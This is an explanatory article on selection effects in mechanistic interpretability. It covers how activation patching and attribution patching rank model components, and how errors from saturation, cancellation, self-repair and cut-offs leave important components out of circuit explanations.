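# Selection effects from explaining only the components that attribution ranks highest

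## From a ranked list of components to an explanation

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to explain a neural network's behaviour by tracing the computation inside it. A language model has anywhere from hundreds to billions of parts to examine, depending on how finely one divides it. Researchers usually pick one behaviour, score every part by how much it seems to affect that behaviour, and study only the parts with the highest scores. The published explanation describes what those parts do and how they work together.

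People who explain only the highest-ranked components never examine a component with a low score, even if the model depends on it. Any such explanation therefore raises the question of what its readers miss because the low-scoring components were filtered out first.

### The parts of a model

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a long vector of numbers for each one. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel. The stream is the sum of the token's initial vector and everything that earlier layers have added, and it does no processing of its own. After the last layer, the model turns the stream at the final token into a number, called a logit, for each possible next token. The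 higher a token's logit, the higher the probability the model assigns to it.

Two kinds of component, attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, read from the stream and write back to it. Attention heads move information between tokens. A head at one position gives weights to the earlier positions and copies information from them into its own. The heads in a layer run in parallel and their outputs add up, so it is natural to score them one at a time. MLP layers work within a single position, through many simple units called neurons. GPT-2 small, an old OpenAI model that much of this research still uses, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, for a total of 144 heads.

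Single neurons rarely have one readable meaning. Many researchers therefore score sparse-autoencoder latents instead. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activation x (the vector of numbers at some point in the computation) as a sum of directions from a dictionary:

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

Each v is a direction, called a latent, and often matches a recognisable concept, such as a plural noun. Each f is the strength of that direction on this input, and b is a constant. Almost all the strengths are zero on any one input. The last term, ε, is whatever the dictionary does not capture. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) keeps ε as a separate component so that the pieces add up to the whole activation. These dictionaries can be very large. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* uses 2 million latents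 for one middle layer of the GPT-4o base model.

### Activation patching

The standard way to test whether a component matters is to change it and see what happens to the output. Activation patching does this with two prompts that differ in one key detail. For example, the clean prompt might be "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should continue with "Mary". The corrupted prompt replaces the second "John" with "Mary", so the right continuation becomes "John".

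The score is usually the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Nanda explains in *Attribution Patching* that parts of the model that only detect that a name should come next raise both logits equally, so taking the difference cancels their contributions and leaves only what favors one name over the other.

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, describe the procedure as three runs of the model:

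1. Run the clean prompt and store every activation.
2. Run the corrupted prompt and store those activations too.
3. Run one of the prompts again, but overwrite one component's activation with the stored value from the other run. Everything downstream recomputes. Read off the new logit difference.

The third run can go in either direction. Noising puts a corrupted value into the clean run, and denoising puts a clean value into the corrupted run. With Y for the logit difference:

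noising effect = Y(clean) − Y(clean, with the component at its corrupted value)

denoising effect = Y(corrupted, with the component at its clean value) − Y(corrupted)

In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) call these the natural indirect effect and the pure indirect effect, terms from causal statistics.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that noising tests whether a component is necessary to maintain the behaviour, while denoising tests whether it is sufficient to restore it. In their example, component C of a tiny circuit depends on components A and B. If C needs both (an AND gate), noising either one breaks the behaviour, but denoising A alone does not restore it because B is still corrupted. If C needs only one of them (an OR gate), noising A does nothing because B still carries the clean value, but denoising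 finds both. Noising therefore overlooks OR gates, yet it is the current default for measuring importance in transformers, according to Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*.

Patching also measures only the effect of differences between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda compare "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these can find the components that distinguish Merkel from Biden, but not those that handle "the answer is a country", because they do the same thing on both prompts. A component whose activation does not change gets a score of exactly zero, however much the output depends on it. The choice of prompts therefore excludes some components before any ranking takes place. This is sometimes useful, since a narrow pair of prompts isolates one piece of the computation, but the resulting explanation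 leaves out the excluded components too.

Ablation, a cruder method related to patching, removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero, to its average over many prompts, or, in noising, to its value on another prompt.

### The indirect object circuit

The Mary and John sentence comes from the best-known case study in the field. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) set out to explain how GPT-2 small completes such sentences, a task it named indirect object identification (IOI). Across 100,000 generated sentences, the model ranked the right name above the other 99.3% of the time, and the average logit difference between the two was 3.56.

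A person could solve the task by listing the names so far, striking out any name that appears twice, and outputting the one left over. Wang and colleagues concluded that the model does something close to this, using 26 attention heads in seven groups.

| Group | What its heads do |
|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | At the second "John", attend to the first "John" and signal that the name is a repeat |
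| Previous token heads | Copy information about the first "John" onto the token after it |
| Induction heads | Use that copied information to send the same repeat signal by another route |
| S-inhibition heads | Carry the signal to the end of the sentence and turn the name movers' attention away from "John" (S stands for subject) |
| Name mover heads | Attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output |
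| Negative name mover heads | Attend to names in the same way but push the output away from them |
| Backup name mover heads | Do little name-moving normally, but take it over when the name movers are gone |

Researchers label each head by its layer and its number within that layer, both counted from zero. The three name movers are 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, also written L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0.

This work was slow and mostly done by hand. The team started at the output and worked backwards, using a variant called path patching, which changes only what one component sends directly to another. At each stage they looked for heads that influenced the ones they had already found, then tested a guess about what the new heads did. For instance, they had evidence for the name mover label beyond a patching score. Those heads put an average attention probability of 0.59 on the right name. In a separate test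 of whether a head copies whatever name it attends to, all three succeeded more than 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head.

Scoring heads one at a time had not revealed the backup heads. The team found them only when they later knocked out all the name movers at once, to check that they had missed no copies, and saw the logit difference fall by only 5%.

A set of components like this, or of the connections between them, is called a circuit, and is supposedly the part of the model that carries out the behaviour. Wang and colleagues proposed three tests for a circuit. F(C) is the average logit difference when the researcher ablates everything outside the circuit C, and F(M) is the average logit difference of the whole model M.

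**Faithfulness** asks whether the circuit can do the job alone. Wang and colleagues measure the gap |F(M) − F(C)|, which was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance. Later papers often use a ratio instead:

faithfulness = (F(C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅))

Here ∅ is the empty circuit, with every component ablated. A value of 1 means that the circuit recovers all of the performance.

**Completeness** means that removing any subset K from the circuit C leaves about the same performance as removing K from the full model M, so |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small for every K. Suppose a model runs two identical sub-circuits in parallel and needs only one of them. Either one alone is perfectly faithful but incomplete, because removing all of it leaves an empty circuit, while the model can still perform the task with the other.

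**Minimality** means that every member contributes. For each component v, there should be some set K of other members such that removing v makes a real difference once K has been removed.

Only faithfulness takes little compute to check. Twenty-six heads have about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues had to sample them to test completeness. Tests on random subsets and whole groups of heads suggested that the circuit was complete, but a greedy search for bad cases found subsets with a mismatch of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's logit difference. The team also built a naive circuit without the backup or negative name movers. Its faithfulness was comparable to that of the full circuit, so in the case the field knows best, the faithfulness score did not detect that two groups of heads were missing.

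### The cost of exact scores

Activation patching needs a separate run of the model for every component on every prompt. This is easy for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, but not for every neuron in a large model. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) reports that Chinchilla 70B, a Google DeepMind model, has about 2.7 billion neuron activations to patch on a single prompt of 1,024 tokens, counting each neuron once per token position. Patching them all would take about 2.7 billion runs for one pair of prompts, and a reliable average needs many pairs.

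Attribution patching, which Nanda introduced, replaces all those runs with an estimate from calculus. Take one component whose activation on the clean prompt is a, and whose value on the corrupted prompt is a + δ. Let f be the logit difference as a function of that activation, with the prompt held fixed. The true effect of noising is the change f(a + δ) − f(a). A Taylor expansion writes this change as

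f(a + δ) − f(a) = ∇f(a)·δ + ½ δᵀHδ + …

where ∇f(a) is the gradient, the rate at which the logit difference responds to each number in the activation, and H is the matrix of second derivatives, which measures how that rate itself changes along the way. Attribution patching keeps the first term and throws away the rest:

estimated effect = gradient × (corrupted activation − clean activation)

The estimate multiplies the difference in outputs by the gradient element by element and sums the products. If a head's output had two numbers, (2, 1) on the clean prompt and (0, 2) on the corrupted one, the difference would be (−2, 1). With a gradient of (0.5, 0.2), the estimate is −1.0 + 0.2 = −0.8, a predicted fall of 0.8 in the logit difference. Denoising uses the gradient from the corrupted run and reverses the subtraction.

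Attribution patching is fast because a single backward pass through the network yields the derivative of the output with respect to every activation, so two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score everything. Nanda gives the example of GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 heads. Patching each head at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 runs. Attribution patching takes about as much compute as four runs, which makes it roughly 30,000 times faster. He concedes that the comparison is a little unfair, because a sensible researcher would patch whole layers first and subdivide only the interesting ones.

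The estimate is exact if the rest of the network responds linearly to the change, which is often nearly true. Nanda found that the approximation was decent for small components, such as the output of one head, and bad for large ones, such as a whole residual stream. It can also fail on small components because of saturation (the gradient is near zero at the clean activation) or cancellation (two opposite effects almost sum to zero). A common refinement averages the gradient at several points between the two activations, which takes more compute. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses one such method for its large-scale comparisons.

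The ranking also depends on how estimates are averaged over prompts. Kramár and colleagues take the absolute value of each prompt's estimate before averaging, while Marks and colleagues average first and then take the absolute value. A component that pushes the output up on half the prompts and down on the other half scores high by the first rule and near zero by the second. Neither rule is wrong, but the same component can make the cut-off under one and miss it under the other.

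### The cut-off

With cheap scores for everything, the work takes a standard shape:

1. Score every component by attribution patching.
2. Sort by the size of the score.
3. Keep the k highest (a top-k filter), or everything above a threshold.
4. Verify the survivors with real activation patching and drop those with little effect.
5. Label each remaining component by looking at which inputs activate it and what it pushes the model to predict.
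6. Connect the labels into an account of how the behaviour arises.

Not every project includes every step. Kramár and colleagues describe the first four. Bayat Makou and colleagues describe automated circuit discovery as scoring, selection and a faithfulness test, with no separate step for interpreting what each component does. But Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, describe the general pattern as current practice, in which researchers use approximations that need little compute for the broad search and intervene directly only on a short list. Safety researchers filter in a similar way. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) describe an earlier OpenAI method whose first step selects the latents that differ most between two models.

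The verification in step 4 catches only one of the two kinds of error in approximate scores. If a score is too high, an unimportant component makes the list (a false positive), and the researcher finds the error when patching that component has no effect. Step 4 misses the error when a score is too low, because the important component is left off the list (a false negative) and nobody patches it.

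Let S be the set of components that matter and T the set that the filter kept. Verification removes the components in T that are not in S, but it doesn't find the components in S that the filter left out. The fraction of S that is in T is therefore the same after verification as before. Nobody can compute that fraction, because finding the size of S would require patching every component, which the filter is meant to avoid.

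Suppose a head ranks seventh by its true patching effect but 27th by attribution patching. A researcher who verified only the top 20 from attribution patching would get 20 sound measurements but miss that head. In a large model, the fraction verified would be much smaller. Verifying the top 1,024 neuron activations on that Chinchilla prompt would test about four in every ten million.

The method's developers knew this. Nanda presented it as a tool for generating hypotheses and wrote that, for this purpose, false negatives matter far more than false positives. Kramár and colleagues also found that false positives caused little trouble in practice, and they put most of their effort into reducing false negatives and bounding their size. Problems arise when a list that was good enough for generating hypotheses determines which components an explanation covers.

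The cut-off is often chosen for reasons unrelated to the model. Marks and colleagues wanted to explain how two models make a verb agree with its subject across a relative clause, as in "the girls that the teacher sees have". Because a person had to label every component, they kept the work manageable by setting the threshold to give a small circuit with faithfulness just above 0.2. The circuits had 86 components for Pythia-70M and 223 for Gemma-2-2B, each with a faithfulness of 0.21. They left the first third of each circuit out of their faithfulness tests, because early components tend to respond to specific words. In their clear and plausible account, some latents detect whether the subject is singular or plural, others track where the clause ends, and others promote the matching verb form. This account covers about a fifth of the performance that faithfulness measures. Marks and colleagues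 report that figure, but a reader who skips it could easily take the diagram for the whole mechanism.

A component can be missing from the explanation because the gradient gave a poor estimate of its effect, because it matters only when another component fails, because the two prompts did not differ in what it tracks, or because the annotators had to stop before reaching it. In a circuit diagram, each of these omitted components looks the same as one that does nothing. Wang and colleagues could distinguish some of these cases because they had a theory of what the name movers did and looked for backups. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and their co-authors point out that such searches do not scale and are no longer standard practice.

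## Errors in the score of a single component

Attribution patching is accurate when the slope of the output stays about the same between the clean and corrupted activations. Otherwise, the score can be too high or too low.

### Saturated attention

An attention head sets its weights in two steps. It multiplies a query vector from its own position with a key vector from each earlier token, which gives every token an attention score. A function called the softmax then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. If only one score, a, changes, the weight s on that token follows an S-shaped curve,

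s = 1 / (1 + e^(c − a))

where c depends on the other scores. The slope of this curve is s(1 − s). It is steepest at a weight of 0.5 and almost flat near 0 and 1, where researchers call the attention saturated.

Suppose a head puts an attention weight of 0.999 on one token in the clean run, and a patch lowers that token's pre-softmax score by 10. The weight falls to 0.043, a drop of about 0.96. The slope at the starting point is 0.999 × 0.001, or about 0.001, so the linear estimate of the drop is only 10 × 0.001 = 0.01, which is nearly 100 times too small.

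Denoising gives a more accurate estimate in this example because it uses the gradient from the corrupted run, where the weight is 0.043 and the slope is 0.042. The resulting estimate is 0.42, which is still less than half of the true change.

The same curve can also produce overestimates. The name movers in the indirect object circuit put an average weight of 0.59 on the right name, and the slope at 0.59 is 0.24. If a patch lowers the score by 10, the linear estimate is that the weight drops by 2.4, but it can drop by at most 0.59. Patching the component reveals such an overestimate.

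Saturation therefore pushes two groups below the cut-off: the queries and keys of heads that attend almost entirely to one token, and any earlier component that works by changing those queries and keys. Kramár and colleagues found that attribution patching ranked many queries and keys far too low in Pythia-12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters. Their clean prompt named Barcelona and asked for its country, and the corrupted prompt named Beijing. Patching many of these queries and keys changed the attention weights a great deal.

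### Direct and indirect effects that cancel

A component can affect the output directly, through what it adds to the residual stream, and indirectly, through later components that read what it added. Its patching effect is the sum of the two. If they have opposite signs and similar sizes, a small error in either can cancel most of the estimated sum.

For example, suppose a component has a direct effect of +2.0 and an indirect effect of −1.8, so its true total effect is 0.2. The direct effect is easy to estimate, but the indirect effect passes through several curved functions. If the gradient estimate of the indirect effect is 10% too large, the estimated total is 2.0 − 1.98 = 0.02, a tenth of the true value.

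Cancellation occurs when a later layer partly undoes a component's effect, and it depends heavily on the prompt. Kramár and colleagues found that it mattered less when they averaged over many prompt pairs, because two effects that nearly cancel on one pair usually don't cancel on another.

### The AtP* corrections

In 2024 Kramár and colleagues proposed a corrected version of attribution patching, AtP*, with one change for each problem.

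The fix for saturation is to recalculate the softmax instead of approximating it. The method scores a query by combining the corrupted query with the clean keys, computing the resulting attention weights, and multiplying the change in those weights by the gradient with respect to them. In the example above, the estimate then uses the true drop of 0.96 instead of 0.01. Keys are harder to score because changing one key alters the attention of every later position that attends to it, but there is an efficient way to do the calculation. Scoring all queries and keys this way takes less extra computation than two forward passes.

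The change applies only to the scores of the queries and keys. An earlier head that influences a query still gets its score from the ordinary gradient, which passes back through the flat part of the softmax.

For cancellation they introduced GradDrop. It repeats the backward pass once for each layer, and each time it blocks the gradient that flows through that layer's contribution to the residual stream. If the layer carried one of the two opposing effects, the other one now shows up in full. For a model with L layers, the final score is

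score = (1 / (L − 1)) × the sum over layers of |estimate with that layer blocked|

Take the component with effects of +2.0 and −1.8 again, in a 12-layer model, and suppose the whole indirect effect runs through one later layer. Blocking that layer gives an estimate of 2.0. Blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other ten gives 0.02. The score is 2.2 / 11 = 0.2, ten times the plain estimate. (The exact match with the true effect is luck. GradDrop only needs to keep the score from collapsing.)

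On the Barcelona prompt, the softmax correction removed most of the false negatives among attention components, and GradDrop added little. GradDrop did more for MLP neurons, where it rescued the largest ones that the plain method had missed. The evidence that these were cases of cancellation is thinner. Kramár and colleagues compare the direct and total effects of three rescued neurons. For two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total, as expected if something later undid most of it. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between two indirect routes.

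Few important components were still missed after both changes, and finding 90% of the important components took much less compute than finding all of them. AtP* is not guaranteed to find every important component, but the paper adds a sampling test that bounds how large a missed effect could be.

### Attention that moves to a second copy

Attention can also have a zero gradient without being saturated. *GIM* (Edin, Csordás et al., 2025) gives the example of a head that splits its attention between two tokens carrying the same information. The weights on three tokens are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and their values are 1, 1 and 0. Lowering the first token's attention score moves attention to the second, which has the same value, so the head's output does not change.

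To see why the gradient vanishes, let gⱼ be how much the output logit z rises per unit of attention on token j. The derivative with respect to the attention score aⱼ can be written as

∂z/∂aⱼ = sⱼ (gⱼ − Σₖ sₖgₖ)

The sum is the average of what the head currently reads. A token's score has a large gradient only if that token contributes more or less than this average. In the example, the average is 1 and g is also 1 for each of the first two tokens, so the gradients of both scores are exactly zero. Attribution therefore underestimates components that direct attention to information the prompt contains more than once.

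Exact patching of one score also gives zero here, so the gradient is a correct estimate of a patching effect that is itself misleading.

GIM (gradient interaction modifications) changes the backward pass to give such components a larger score. It leaves the forward pass unchanged, but when computing the gradient it recomputes the softmax with all the attention scores divided by 2, which flattens the weights. Weights of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 become about 0.45, 0.45 and 0.09, so the term in brackets rises from 0.02 to 0.09 for each of the first two tokens. GIM also holds the model's normalisation factors fixed and halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two varying quantities.

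Edin and colleagues compared GIM with attribution patching and with the softmax part of AtP*, one layer at a time. They ablated the highest-ranked parts of each layer, then the lowest-ranked parts, and measured how much the output changed. On Llama-3.2 1B, GIM gave clearly better rankings in the early layers, while integrated gradients (which averages the gradient at several points between the two activations) was slightly ahead in the middle and late layers. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that flattening the softmax changes the gradient in many ways, so they cannot show that the improvement comes from handling duplicated information. In a related test on input tokens, the flattening sometimes made results worse for Qwen-2.5 1.5B, and they could not determine why.

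GIM's scores are also poor estimates of the patching effect for the heads where that effect is largest. Zhang and Wang measured the error on the five heads with the largest true effects and found GIM significantly worse than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 combinations of model and task. This is consistent with GIM's purpose, since it is designed to raise scores that single patches would leave near zero. As a result, a researcher who ranks components with GIM and then verifies them by patching one at a time will discard the components that GIM was meant to recover.

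### The second-order correction

Zhang and Wang went after the error term directly. The largest term that attribution patching drops from the Taylor expansion is usually ½ δᵀHδ, which combines the change in the activation, δ, with the second derivatives, H. They add it back:

corrected estimate = gradient · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

Differentiating the product gradient · δ gives Hδ, known as a Hessian-vector product, without building the whole matrix H. Multiplying Hδ by δ gives the missing term.

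Zhang and Wang found that a simpler measure, the curvature of the neuron's own activation function, does not work for correcting the scores of MLP neurons. The curvature of the whole downstream network was 2 to 66 times the local curvature, depending on the model, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). A correction based on the local curvature produced errors above 750%, far worse than no correction. The errors usually come from what later layers do with a neuron's output, so nobody can tell which neurons have unreliable scores by looking at the neurons alone.

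In GPT-2 small, for example, head L4H11, an early member of the indirect object circuit, has a true effect of 0.765, the seventh largest of the 144 heads. Attribution patching estimates the effect at 0.174 and ranks the head 27th. The full correction raises the estimate to 0.404 and moves the head up to 12th. With a cut-off at 20 heads, the uncorrected ranking contains 95% of the true top 20, and the corrected ranking contains all of them.

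The results are weaker on another standard task, in which the model completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Over 200 such prompts in GPT-2 small, attribution patching recovered 70% of the true top five heads, and a more compute-intensive version of the correction raised this to 83%. For the true top 20 heads, the figures were only 49% and 54%.

The correction is least reliable when the patch is large. In the saturated example, the second-order term adds 0.05 to the estimate of 0.01, giving 0.06 against a true drop of 0.96. The curve bends too little at its flat end for the second derivative there to predict the steep drop. To reduce this error, Zhang and Wang split the patch into several smaller steps and apply the correction at each one. In this example, five steps give an estimate of 0.99, close to the true 0.96. They prove that, for sufficiently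 smooth functions, the bound on the remaining error shrinks with the square of the number of steps.

On Pythia-410M and the indirect object task, the single-step correction overshot so badly that the error on the top five heads rose from 22% to 47%. Five steps brought it down to 18%, only a little better than no correction. (These percentages, and the others for top-five heads below, are average errors as a share of the range of true effects.)

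### What it costs to flag a bad score

Zhang and Wang also propose a warning sign for unreliable estimates:

reliability score = |½ δᵀHδ| / |first-order estimate|

A value near 0 means the missing term is small, and a value near 1 means it is about as large as the estimate. L4H11 scores 1.32. The saturated example scores about 5, which is a clear warning even though the single-step correction barely helps. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but it also flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of the flags were right.

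The paper recommends scoring every component with attribution patching, flagging the unreliable estimates, and correcting only those. It reports that this captures 97% of the benefit of correcting every estimate with 28% of the compute. However, the numerator of the reliability score is the correction, so anyone who has computed the score for a component already has its corrected estimate. The claimed saving leaves out the compute needed to decide which estimates to flag. The score is still useful for choosing which components to patch exactly or to correct in several steps.

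A further difficulty is how to get the second-order term for every component at once. Zhang and Wang describe a shared calculation that handles all components in two backward passes and then reads off each component's part. If δ stacks the changes of all the components together, the part belonging to component i is

δᵢᵀHᵢᵢδᵢ + Σ (over j ≠ i) δᵢᵀHᵢⱼδⱼ

Only the first piece belongs in the estimate for patching component i alone. The rest describes what happens when other components change at the same time, and it can be much larger. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, measured it in Qwen3-8B on the indirect object task. With all 1,152 heads included, the combined size of a head's interaction terms was typically 77 times that of its own term.

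Isolating the first piece exactly takes a separate Hessian-vector product for each component. In the follow-up, one product took about as long as 15 exact patches. The patches ran in batches of 16 and the products ran one by one, so better engineering might narrow the gap. For now, patching is the faster way to check a particular head.

### Correcting many scores from a few exact measurements

The follow-up's own method, Guided-AP, uses patching instead of second derivatives. Each exact patch reveals a component's true effect and how wrong its estimate was. Zhang and colleagues noticed that these errors on a single prompt tend to have the same sign, so a small sample can provide some information about the unpatched components.

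With a budget of 256 patches for one MLP layer, the method works as follows:

1. Estimate every neuron's effect with attribution patching.
2. Sort the neurons by the size of the estimate, divide them into eight equal groups, and patch 64 neurons drawn evenly from the groups.
3. Take the median error of those 64 and add it to the estimate of every neuron that remains unpatched.
4. Spend the other 192 patches on the neurons with the largest estimates.

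The sample has to include low-scoring neurons, because errors at the top of a ranking are a bad guide to errors further down. When the median error came from the highest-scoring neurons instead, the adjusted estimates were worse than the unadjusted ones in eight of nine settings.

Compared with spending the same computing time on exact patches of the largest estimates, Guided-AP lowered the average error on Gemma-2-9B by 17% for indirect objects, 20% for subject-verb agreement and 26% for factual completion. The reductions on two larger Qwen models ranged from 11% to 24%. The table gives results for the indirect object task on Gemma, where one layer has 14,336 neurons. The error is the sum of all the mistakes divided by the sum of all the true effects.

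| Method | Error | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching alone | 1.47% | 0.3 |
| Exact patching of the largest estimates | 1.29% | 2.6 |
| Second-order correction of 256 neurons | 1.32% | 18.7 |
| Second-order correction of 256 neurons in four steps | 1.31% | 131.5 |
| Guided-AP with 256 patches | 0.95% | 2.7 |
| Exact patching of every neuron | 0% | 125.2 |

Correcting 256 neurons in four steps took longer than patching all 14,336 of them, and was less accurate.

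Guided-AP makes the scores more accurate but barely changes which components rank highest. It adds the same number to every unpatched estimate, which preserves their order, except that positive and negative effects can swap places when the ranking ignores signs. Both methods already found nearly all of the ten largest effects. A neuron whose estimate is unusually bad for its layer, for example because of saturation, gets the same small adjustment as all the others.

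Zhang and colleagues also tried learning a separate correction for each attention head from 50 earlier prompts. This cut the error in average effects by 75% to 79% on factual completion, but raised it by 52% for Qwen2.5-7B on indirect objects. To save compute, they measured only the heads with the largest estimates. On factual completion, only 13% to 18% of the heads received a correction. A head that attribution patching badly underestimates is unlikely to be measured, so the correction repeats the original selection problem.

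### When the linear estimate is good enough

Much of the time, plain attribution patching is accurate. Zhang and Wang measured the typical (median) error for different kinds of component in models from 124 million to 2.8 billion parameters:

| Component | Typical error | After the second-order correction |
|---|---|---|
| Output of an attention head | 4–7% | 0.5–1.3% |
| Neuron, after its activation function | 4–6% | 4–6% |
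| Neuron, before its activation function | 33–35% | 12–16% |
| Output of a whole MLP layer | 46% | 16% |
| Whole residual stream | 42–45% | 14% |

A neuron sums its inputs and passes the total through a nonlinear function. For the same neuron, the estimate is much more accurate when the patch is applied after that function, because it doesn't have to approximate the nonlinearity. Exact patching gives the same answer at either point, so moving the patch doesn't change the effect being estimated. Estimates for sparse-autoencoder latents were also accurate, with a correlation above 0.999 with the true effects for about 2,500 latents at each of two layers of GPT-2 small.

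But the list can be incomplete even when the typical error is small. Most components have little effect and are easy to estimate, while the errors are concentrated in a few. In one GPT-2 example from Zhang and colleagues, four heads accounted for 80% of the total error. Zhang and Wang's figures for the five most important heads are correspondingly worse: 18% for GPT-2 small on indirect objects, and 52% for Gemma-2-2B and 69% for Pythia-410M on factual completion.

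None of the corrections reduces the error much for the last two tasks. Even integrated gradients at ten points leaves errors of 41% and 64%, although with enough points it should converge on the exact effect. Either the output changes abruptly somewhere along the path, or something other than curvature causes the errors. The corrupted prompts for these tasks replaced one word with a random one, a cruder change than swapping a name.

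The case for avoiding the linear estimate is clearest for large components. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) replaced the output of each of the six blocks of Pythia-70M with its average and compared the measured effects with those predicted by attribution patching and integrated gradients. The correlation was 0.05 for attribution patching and 0.98 for integrated gradients. In a tiny transformer that McCann trained five times to match brackets, the correlation for attribution patching was negative in three of the five runs, so its ranking in those runs was worse than a random one.

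McCann's explanation is that the gradient is small and noisy in a fully trained model. This probably depends on the metric. He used the training loss, and training pushes the average slope of the loss towards zero. Training does not do that to the difference between two names' logits, so his results are weaker evidence about the usual setup. They also cover only six blocks and ten toy components. A model has few enough blocks that their effects can be measured directly instead of estimated.

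The linear estimate is therefore a reasonable way to rank heads, latents and post-activation neurons if the two prompts are similar and the relevant attention is not saturated. But a low score is poor evidence that a particular component does nothing.

### Scores that count only direct contributions

Some rankings score each component by its direct contribution to the predicted token's logit instead of estimating patching effects. Since the residual stream is a sum, one can compute this contribution by projecting what the component added to the stream onto the direction for that token, with the final normalisation held fixed. The calculation needs no gradient or second prompt, and the contributions add up exactly.

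A score that measures only a component's direct effect on the output leaves out everything the component does through later components. In the indirect object circuit, the name movers write the answer to the output and would score high. The duplicate token, previous token, induction and S-inhibition heads mostly work by influencing the name movers, so they would score low, although the model needs them to pick the right name.

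Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, compared direct contributions with patching in two reward models, which grade answers to train another model. A reward model outputs one number instead of a logit for every token, so there is only one direction to project onto. Nadaf used both methods to score all 64 attention and MLP layers in each model on pairs of a better and a worse answer.

The last MLP layers generally ranked highest by direct contribution. The final one was in the top ten for at least 192 of 200 pairs on every quality he ranked. Patching ranked the components very differently. For one pair about helpfulness in the Skywork model, the last three MLP layers had the largest direct contributions, while the first two MLP layers and the first attention layer had the largest patching effects. The table gives the rank correlations between the two methods, where 1 means the same order and −1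 the reverse.

| Model | Helpfulness | Correctness | Safety | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | −0.445 | −0.255 | −0.067 | −0.256 |
| ArmoRM | −0.282 | 0.125 | 0.075 | −0.027 |

Each correlation comes from a single pair of answers, so the exact values mean little. Still, none of the six is as strongly positive as one would want before using direct contributions as a filter.

Nadaf attributes the disagreement to redundancy, meaning that other parts of the model compensate for a missing late MLP layer. Redundancy cannot fully explain the result for the final MLP layer, because no layer comes after it to compensate. A simpler possibility is that the final MLP layer added about the same amount to the reward for both answers, in which case swapping its output would change almost nothing.

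The experiment shows that the two rankings differ, but the patching ranking is not a reliable standard for judging the other. Patching the first MLP layer changed the reward by 30 points, while the average gap between a better and a worse helpfulness answer was about 6 points. Swapping an early layer's output between two differently worded answers probably disrupts the model's representation of the text more than it isolates what makes one answer better.

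Direct contributions can also be positive or negative, so a cut-off set as a share of the total is ambiguous. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, added up the contributions of individual neurons and attention channels in 18 models. The total against the predicted token was typically seven times as large as the net total in its favour. Suppose that the contributions in favour sum to 8 and those against to −7. Covering 90% of the absolute total then means accounting for 13.5 units, while covering 90% of the net means accounting for 0.9, which a few large contributions may supply. In Oskin's models, the first rule selected between 3,000 and 200,000 components for a single prediction, and the second selected dozens.

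Oskin argues that the shorter list is the real circuit and that most of the opposing contributions are a by-product of how the model manages its residual stream. Most of them may be. But a list that only has to reach the net total can do so with components that favour the answer, before it includes any that oppose it. The negative name movers in GPT-2 small, for example, are heads known to oppose the answer and still belong in the circuit.

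## Backup heads and self-repair

Exact patching can give a score near zero to a component that does most of the work, if another component takes over when the first is missing. Consider a model with two parts. The primary, P, writes 1 to the output. The backup, B, reads what P wrote and writes 1 − P. The output is their sum:

y = P + B = P + (1 − P) = 1

| Ablated | P writes | B writes | Output |
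|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| P only | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A researcher who ablates one component at a time finds no effect for P or B and drops both, although the output depends entirely on the pair. Attribution patching also gives both a score of zero. Raising P slightly raises the output directly but lowers B by the same amount, so the derivative for P is 1 − 1 = 0. The derivative for B is 1, but attribution patching multiplies it by the change in B's activation, which is zero because B already writes zero and is ablated to zero.

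GradDrop would rescue P, because blocking the gradient through B's layer leaves P's direct effect of 1. B would still score zero.

A backup head is an attention head whose contribution grows when the heads that normally perform a task are missing. Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair.

### The backup name movers

Wang and colleagues exposed the backup heads in GPT-2 small by knocking out the name mover heads as a group. With the name movers still knocked out, they searched again for heads that directly affect the logits, and different heads ranked highest.

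They labelled eight of them backup name movers. They describe the choice as arbitrary. A head had to affect the logit difference by more than 2% and not already belong to another group. Before the knockout, the eight behaved differently from one another. Four attended to the right name and copied it, much as the name movers do. Two attended equally to both names and copied both, and the last two mostly followed the subject, "John". The label describes what happened after the knockout and does not imply that the heads share a mechanism.

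Wang and colleagues suspected that backup heads result from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them.

### Self-repair in other models and ordinary text

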